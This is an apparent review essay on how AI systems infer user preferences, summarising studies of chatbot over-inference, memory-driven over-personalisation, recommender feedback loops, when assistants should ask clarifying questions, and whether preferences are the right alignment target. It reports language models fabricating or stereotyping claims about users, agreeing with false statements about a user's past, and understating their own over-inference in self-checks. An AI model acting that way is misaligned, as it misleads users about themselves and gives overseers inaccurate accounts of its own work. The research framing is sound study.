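If the woman tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, and it notes that she enjoys yoga, the claim is unsupported but could well be true. If she says that she eats cake every day, and it notes that she likes cake, the claim is well supported, but it is false if she eats the cake only to please the café's owner. Anyone who reads the conversation can spot an unsupported claim, but they would need to know more about her to spot a false one.

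Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measure over-inference, which they define as making claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. Their test, MirageBench, uses 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes. They give a model three facts about a person, for example that he works as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. The model then carries out six tasks for him, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing what his home probably looks like.

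A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified every claim about the user and sorted them into four categories. Grounded claims restate the facts, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step beyond them. Stereotyped claims rely on assumptions about people of that kind, and fabricated claims have no basis in the facts. Sun and colleagues counted stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference. Across 143,616 claims by 12 models, the over-inference rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

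One person checked 400 of these judgements without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. This suggests that the judge applied the definition much as a careful reader would, though a second person might have applied it differently.

The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because some of the tasks invite invention. The models had instructions to be specific and personal, and describing a stranger's home from three facts means making most of it up. In that task, 58% of the claims were over-inference, compared with 27% when the models chose a present. If the user asked for a weekend itinerary, even the claim that he was planning a trip counted as unsupported, because it wasn't among the three facts. Sun and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound for tasks like this.

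The over-inference rates also don't show how many of the claims in the six tasks were false. Sun and colleagues don't report that number, although the judge could see each person's full profile and flagged claims that contradicted it. They do report that when models just listed what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences as incorrect. They contrast this with the over-inference rates to argue that models over-infer in the tasks even though they are able to infer correctly. The contrast is hard to interpret if "incorrect" means false, because a model could make many unsupported guesses of which few were false.

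A company that relies on each model to check its own claims could miss over-inference. Qwen3-8B classed only 13% of its claims as over-inference, though it had the highest rate according to the judge. Across the 12 models, those that classed fewer of their own claims as over-inference tended to over-infer more, but with so few models this could be chance. Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model, where they gave some indication of which contained the most over-inference.

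Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot over several conversations, with only two invented people and eight rounds each. By the end, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes per person and GPT-5.4-nano 15. The researchers had told the models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some accumulation was inevitable. But they found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that entry after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

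### Mistakes about real people

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used 550 real conversations between 50 people and a chatbot. A model extracted lasting attributes of each person, such as "prefers bullet points", and human annotators judged whether the conversations supported them. The share of attributes that the annotators rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for synthetic ones based on invented people with three facts each. Most earlier studies had used synthetic conversations.

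The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify the reasons for the annotators' doubts. In 54% of cases the model had generalised too far, for example by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16% it had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user. When one person asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that he had five years of marketing experience.

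Annotators and five language models then decided which attributes should affect the answer to a new request. Annotators chose about 20% of them, while the models chose between 40% and 60%. Finally, annotators compared generic answers with answers personalised using only the attributes that people had agreed were relevant. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as equal to or worse than the generic ones, though the average rating slightly favoured personalisation, at 3.18 on a scale where 3 was neutral.

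Like MirageBench, this study measures whether claims about a person are supported, not whether they are true. The annotators hadn't written the conversations, so they could tell that a request for a translation was weak evidence that someone was learning French, but not whether the person was learning it. They also couldn't be sure which answer the person would have preferred, and they disagreed fairly often. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the best judge of a personalised answer is the person it is for.

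### True preferences in the wrong place

A chatbot can misjudge what someone wants even when its notes about them are accurate. Suppose a user often talks about cooking, the chatbot has noted this, and she asks for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways browsers fetch web pages. If the chatbot explains it with recipes, it has assumed that because she likes cooking, she wants to hear about it now, which she may not.

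Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) test for this kind of misuse, which they call over-personalisation, in *OP-Bench*. They wrote 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. Some questions are unrelated to the speaker's interests, and others are designed to make the model agree with something wrong. The largest group, just over half, checks whether the model keeps giving similar answers to different questions. They tested six language models, all released by the end of 2025, with four kinds of memory system. The models scored between 26% and 61% lower with memory than without it.

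Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model with no notes about someone can't bring them into an answer. The systems' indiscriminate use of notes is more informative. They retrieved notes even when nothing in them was relevant, and the models gave each word of the notes, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

One group of 200 questions comes closer to testing for false attribution. Each question assumes something plausible but untrue about the user's past, which the model should refuse to confirm. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 without memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Its notes could have helped it spot the error, but it agreed with the false assumption much more often when it had them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without memory and 14 to 17 with it.

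| Study | What it measures | Who or what judged | Does it show that attributions were false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Whether users say they want what the algorithm picks | The users themselves | Not directly, since users may misreport what they want |
| Sun and colleagues | Claims that go beyond three known facts | A language model, with one human check | No, only that they lacked support |
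| Zhang and colleagues | Support for attributes, their relevance, and the quality of answers | Human annotators, not the users | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Misuse of remembered information | Mostly a language model | Only where the model confirms an untrue statement about the user |

### How a wrong guess can confirm itself

A false attribution does more harm when the person's later choices can't correct it, and often they can't, because the system that made the mistake also selects the options she chooses from.

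Suppose that the woman enjoys cake videos and salad videos equally, and watches half of whatever appears in her feed. One week she looks up a cake recipe for a friend. The recommender system infers that she prefers cake, and fills eight of the next ten places in her feed with cake videos. She watches four cake videos and one salad video. If the system only counts what she watches, it will infer that she prefers cake by four to one. It keeps showing her eight cake videos out of ten, and her viewing each week seems to confirm a preference she doesn't have.

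This resembles the case in which the café had run out of salad, except that here the system observing her choices also limited her options. A more careful system would divide the number of videos of each kind she watched by the number it had shown her, and find that she watches half of each kind. But if it stops showing her one kind, it will never collect the evidence that it was wrong about her preferences.

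More behavioural data doesn't always help to identify someone's preferences. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) require a lot of evidence before they infer a preference from a social media history. Nearly 64% of the events in their data are skipped posts, and they never infer a preference from a single skip, because the person may have been busy or distracted. They give an explicit action, such as a like, one point and an implicit one, such as a lingering view, half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points of explicit evidence (20 likes) or 50 points of implicit evidence (100 lingering views).

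These thresholds protect well against accidents but less well against repeated errors. The woman could reach 100 lingering views of cake because the feed kept showing it to her, or because she always lingers on things she wishes she had scrolled past.

Her choices may also change her preferences. After a year of cake videos, she might come to like them more than salad videos, and the system's attribution would then be true. It would still have been false at first, and its later truth wouldn't show that the system had served her well, just as an adaptive preference doesn't show that someone's circumstances are fair.

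The example shows how a loop can keep a false preference in place, but none of these studies shows how often this happens. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the feed of recent tweets that the study used for comparison. They couldn't measure this effect because they collected each person's feeds at only one point in time. The pilot by Sun and colleagues recorded what the models stored, but not how people responded to it.

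### What is lost by not guessing

A company could avoid false attributions by inferring nothing, but its users would often be worse off. Google Maps produced better routes by inferring preferences from past trips, and even on Twitter people wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets. Most people rarely use controls or answer surveys that would tell a platform what they want, so a company that inferred nothing could only offer everyone the same feed. A feed designed for the average user may suit unusual users badly.

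Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing a chatbot's notes before it answered. The methods that most reduced over-personalisation, by up to 20%, often made the chatbot worse at recalling and using what people had told it, by up to 8.5%.

Sun and colleagues write that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, since only about a quarter of the claims restated something the user had said. But they classed about another third as reasonable inferences, so a chatbot that stopped stereotyping and fabricating could still personalise, for example by suggesting a chalk bag for a climber's birthday.

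Some unsupported claims are also easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program on the annotators' judgements to flag doubtful attributes, and had the original model revise or delete them. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The method can't catch a false attribute if the conversation provides good evidence for it.

How much evidence a system should need depends on what it will do with the guess. Suppose the woman has asked for three vegetarian recipes, and a chatbot is choosing a restaurant for her. Putting a vegetarian restaurant at the top of the list might benefit her by 3 units if she is vegetarian and harm her by 1 if she isn't. It is then worth doing whenever the chance that she is vegetarian exceeds 25%. Now suppose the chatbot is filling in a form for a week-long retreat that will serve her only what the form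 says. Wrongly ticking the vegetarian box might harm her by 20, so if the benefit of being right is still 3, the chatbot should be at least 87% sure before ticking it. Since its only evidence is three recipe requests, it would do better to ask her.

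## What asking people adds to watching them

The woman from the café could tell a chatbot in one sentence that she isn't vegetarian, or that she wants her family to scatter her ashes at sea. Someone who only watched her might never learn either. But people find many of their wants hard to put into words, so what they say can also be poor evidence. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an AI agent predicts people's choices better from their earlier choices or from their written instructions.

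### Past choices against written instructions

In the experiment, American adults each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment and a gamble on a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Their pay could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded people who wrote nothing informative or pasted in text, which left 267 participants.

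The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One copy was given only a person's 13 earlier choices, and another was given only the instructions. The table shows how often these and some other versions predicted the new choices.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's earlier choices | 73% |
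| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices | 75% |

Claude predicted choices fairly well knowing nothing about the person, partly because some of the lotteries were clearly better than the alternatives. Reading the instructions added 6 percentage points to its accuracy, and seeing the earlier choices added 9. Two earlier choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from the hard questions or from those designed to reveal inconsistencies. With two easy ones, Claude predicted only 68% of choices correctly.

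These averages hide large differences between people. The earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, the instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Participants also chose which of the two an agent should use on their behalf. Among those for whom one predicted better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Most participants picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

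Ellis and Huang think participants' instructions did worse because people struggled to express their preferences. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices did. A written description can therefore contain the information. But Claude worked out its descriptions from the participants' choices, so the result leaves open whether participants could have provided that information themselves.

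The results were similar with another model, GPT-5.4, but the two models differed when a person's instructions conflicted with their past behaviour. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A company that builds an assistant on one of these models is therefore also choosing, perhaps without realising it, how much weight the assistant gives to what customers say relative to what they have done.

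### What the experiment could not test

Ellis and Huang scored each version by what people chose later. This is a sensible way to test predictions of behaviour, but it can't show that the choices express what people want.

Leonard Savage revised his inconsistent preferences between gambles on reflection. Had he taken part in the experiment, he might have told the agent to choose consistently, then slipped back into his old inconsistent choices when he saw the new lotteries. His instructions would have counted as the worse guide, even though they described the choices he endorsed.

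Instructions fell furthest behind choices in accuracy among people whose earlier choices contained the most inconsistencies of Savage's kind. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of the instructions and 2.6 in that of the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of them may have described a rule they wanted to follow and then failed to follow it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices diverge.

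The comparison also favoured past choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. There is no similar record of past choices from which to predict what a woman wants done with her ashes.

### Starting from comparisons in the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. Armstrong then proposed starting from the comparisons people make in their heads. In *Partial preferences and models*, he calls these "partial preferences" because each concerns only a few features of the world. When he wonders whether to walk or run home, he may think about how tired he is and how he will look, but he doesn't think about Sweden's national income or the position of the space probe Voyager 2.

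Let y stand for the features someone is thinking about, z for everything in the background, and y + z for the complete situation. A person has a partial preference for y₁ over y₂ if she judges that

y₁ + z is better than y₂ + z, for every z in the range she takes for granted.

The range of circumstances matters. Armstrong, for example, would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on his head. Similarly, the woman may prefer the sea to the family plot while assuming that her sister won't mind. If her sister would be heartbroken, the woman hasn't yet considered whether she would still prefer the sea. A machine that applied her preference anyway would be acting on one she might not have.

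Armstrong has since marked this definition obsolete and replaced it with a preorder, a ranking that can leave some pairs of options uncompared. A preorder is more general but, he admits, less like the way people think.

People have only a few of these comparisons in mind at any moment. To find the others, Armstrong suggests one-step hypotheticals, which are events that prompt someone to make a comparison, such as a friend's question, an item on television, or a solicitor asking about funeral wishes. The judgement counts whether or not the person says it aloud. Each event should be short, and the first of its kind in perhaps a week, so that it disturbs the person's views as little as possible.

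No one could ask her every such question, so a machine would have to estimate how she would react to most of them. It would then combine her actual and estimated judgements into one overall ranking, giving some judgements more weight than others.

Unlike watching a person, this method could find wants that she has never acted on. It still depends on normative assumptions about which of her judgements should count. The estimated reactions are a further risk, because a language model that can invent a description of a stranger's home from three facts could just as easily invent her answers.

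### Whether the question creates the preference

Armstrong expects one-step hypotheticals partly to reveal what people already prefer and partly to force them to make up their minds. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that questions can force people to make up their minds, some of which Kanwal and Tran (2026) review in *Constructive Alignment*. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. They express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions also affect their answers.

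Answering questions about preferences can also change what people prefer. After people choose between two things, they tend to value the chosen one more than before and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences influences how those preferences form.

A question can distort someone's report of a preference she already has, so the evidence doesn't show that people have no preferences until someone asks. Choosing changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, and the woman who can't stand the radio station would presumably still hate it however the nurse phrased the question. The objection is much more serious for matters a person has never considered, which are also the matters on which one-step hypotheticals were supposed to help most.

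A questioner can reduce the problem by asking in more than one way. The solicitor might ask at one meeting whether the woman wants her ashes scattered at sea, and at another whether she wants to lie beside her parents. If she chooses the sea both times, the wording probably didn't produce her answer, though she may be standing by what she said before. If she agrees to whatever he mentions, he should record that she hasn't decided.

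Kanwal and Tran want designers to go further and control how their systems change people. In their model, what someone prefers tomorrow depends on her preferences and beliefs today, what the machine does, and how it presents her options. Designers would then rule out some ways of influencing her, such as those that create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her long-term values, or those she couldn't endorse in hindsight.

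Endorsement in hindsight is a weak safeguard on its own, since after a year of cake videos the woman might come to approve of them. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, but someone would have to say which changes are manipulative. They discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Under this rule, the machine would often do nothing. A solicitor who followed it might never mention funerals, and the woman would be buried in the family plot.

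### When a machine should ask

If asking questions has drawbacks, a machine needs a way to decide when to ask one. Researchers often model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward function but only the person knows what it is. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a typical version, the two take turns, and the machine starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them after each of the person's actions. How much it learns from an action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

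Her answers can be evidence in the same way. Suppose the lunch machine thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants salad today. The right lunch is worth 10 to her and the wrong one costs her 10. If it orders salad without asking, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If it asks, a truthful answer guarantees her the right lunch. If reading and answering the message reduces her benefit by 1, she is left with 10 − 1 = 9. So it should ask. It should order without asking only if it is more than 95% sure which lunch she wants.

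Asking is worth less if her answers are unreliable. If they match what she wants 80% of the time, asking her and following her answer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is still better than guessing. If they match less than 75% of the time, guessing is better.

It may also be better to act first and let her correct any mistake. Suppose she can swap the wrong lunch for the right one, but the trouble of swapping lowers its value from 10 to 8. Ordering salad is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, slightly more than asking. But if she makes the swap only half the time, the value falls to 6.7, and the machine should ask.

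*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that applies this reasoning to language models. The system lists several things a user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to different questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks a question only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A question has no value if the answer would reduce the system's uncertainty without changing what it does. For example, the lunch machine has no reason to ask whether she learned to like salad at school.

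In one test, the system planned household tasks for users with unknown preferences. It satisfied 56–59% of those preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system also did better than a version that always asked. In another test, on ambiguous questions, it often concluded that asking was unnecessary when users could easily correct its answers.

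The users in both tests were language models whose instructions gave each one a definite intention, so REVOIR wasn't tested on users who didn't know what they wanted.

### When the person can't answer

Asking the paralysed woman a question she can't answer takes time and reveals nothing, so her doctor has to rely on other evidence, such as what her sister remembers. As with the vegetarian box on the form, whether a 70% guess is good enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

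People who can speak may still not know what they want. If the woman has never tried the café's soup, asking her more questions won't help, but tasting it might show her whether she likes it. The machine can offer her an easy way to find out, and should avoid anything she couldn't undo.

In other cases there may be nothing to find out. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. A machine can therefore attribute a utility function to someone who has none, even after asking her many questions.

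Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. Suppose he also says yes to whichever one a question mentions first. The machine asks him 100 questions and happens to mention fruit first in 60 of them. If it assumes that he has a fixed preference and that his answers match it 80% of the time, his answers are (0.8/0.2)²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely if he prefers fruit as if he prefers cake. The machine becomes practically certain that Joe prefers fruit, although he has no fixed preference between the two.

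The machine could avoid this mistake by including "no preference" among its hypotheses. If Joe were equally likely to give either answer, the same 100 replies would be about 4,700 times as probable as if he preferred fruit. Designers who leave out that hypothesis assume that everyone they serve has a preference about everything the machine asks.

### What people want done with guesses about them

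A machine could show people what it has inferred about them and let them respond, instead of asking open questions. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tried this with 18 regular ChatGPT users. They built a tool that used each person's past conversations to infer their interests, goals, habits, personality, identity and relationships. Participants rated 215 inferences, about 12 each. They chose half of these themselves, and the tool selected the other half for being especially sensitive.

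Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, though people can agree with a false claim about what they want. They were generally curious rather than upset, and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants disliked inferences most when they were both intrusive and surprising. Their comfort with these averaged 1.74, compared with 4.82 for inferences that were neither. Some of the discomfort came from errors. The tool inferred a habit from one participant's single request, and when another participant pasted in a job description, it mistook a detail in it for a fact about that person. But participants were also uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, including one about gender identity and others about unpublished research. They saw no use in the system having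 23 of the 166.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if other companies' tools acted on it. Participants felt they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. One participant would put up with feeling a little "creeped out" if the answers saved her time.

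Participants wanted to correct false inferences and to restrict who could use accurate but private ones. They also wanted some inferences to expire, such as those drawn from a single task, and thought other companies should need their approval to use inferences about them. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing people the messages behind each inference and letting them accept or reject it before the system uses it. The woman who looked up a cake recipe for a friend could then have quickly rejected the inference that led to a year of cake videos.

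Monteiro and colleagues recognise that constant requests for approval could become a burden, and many people might end up accepting everything. The study also had few participants, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and the tool's inferences may differ from ChatGPT's. The study is better evidence of what kinds of control people want than of how many want or would use them.

### Whether preferences are the right target

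So far the machine's job has been to find out what people prefer and act on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong job, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and a preference only summarises these. A machine that knows only that the woman prefers salad can't tell whether she would want it on her birthday, but it might be able to if it knew that she wants to live long enough to see her grandchildren grow up.

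People may not always have a preference between two options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom might be unable to rank them, but that doesn't make her indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 in one country would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

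Preferences also change. If the woman will want something different in five years, an instruction to satisfy her preferences doesn't specify which ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related criticism of language model training, pointing out that developers collect people's judgements once and the model keeps following them as people change.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their role, just as we expect different things of a nurse and a solicitor. In their view, a good assistant wouldn't assume it knows what a user wants, or carry a preference from one setting to another without good reason. It would help the user understand the options in a hard choice without claiming to know which was best. It would respect the user's values, which might sometimes take priority over an immediate request, and it would refuse to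 harm other people for the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, because people who compare two chatbot answers for a company are usually judging which is more helpful or truthful, and may not want either for themselves.

They accept that matching preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Choosing lunch is a small task, but it isn't narrow in this sense for the woman in the café, who hasn't settled how much her health matters compared with her enjoyment.

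One reply is that standards for a role can conflict too. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that these standards can leave an AI system with options it can't rank, just as a person's values can. A chatbot that ought to be both kind and frank might face this problem when a frightened patient asks about her chances. The paper also predicts that developers will keep using preferences anyway, partly because there is so much data on behaviour.

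Someone also has to set the standards for assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. *Position* (2026), which calls for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, instead puts a fixed minimum first and accepts that this would exclude a vast array of actual preferences. A defender of preferences can reply that people will bring their preferences to any negotiation. An assistant that puts someone's values ahead of her request could also send her salad every day in the name of her health, so the standards would need to protect her right to order cake.

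The objection is convincing against the idea that everyone has a complete and stable ranking that a machine should discover and satisfy, but it gives much less reason to stop asking people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, and Tan Zhi-Xuan also worked on REVOIR, which does that. A nurse might turn off the radio because her patient wants silence, or because a good nurse respects her patients' wishes, but either way she first has to find out that the patient wants silence.
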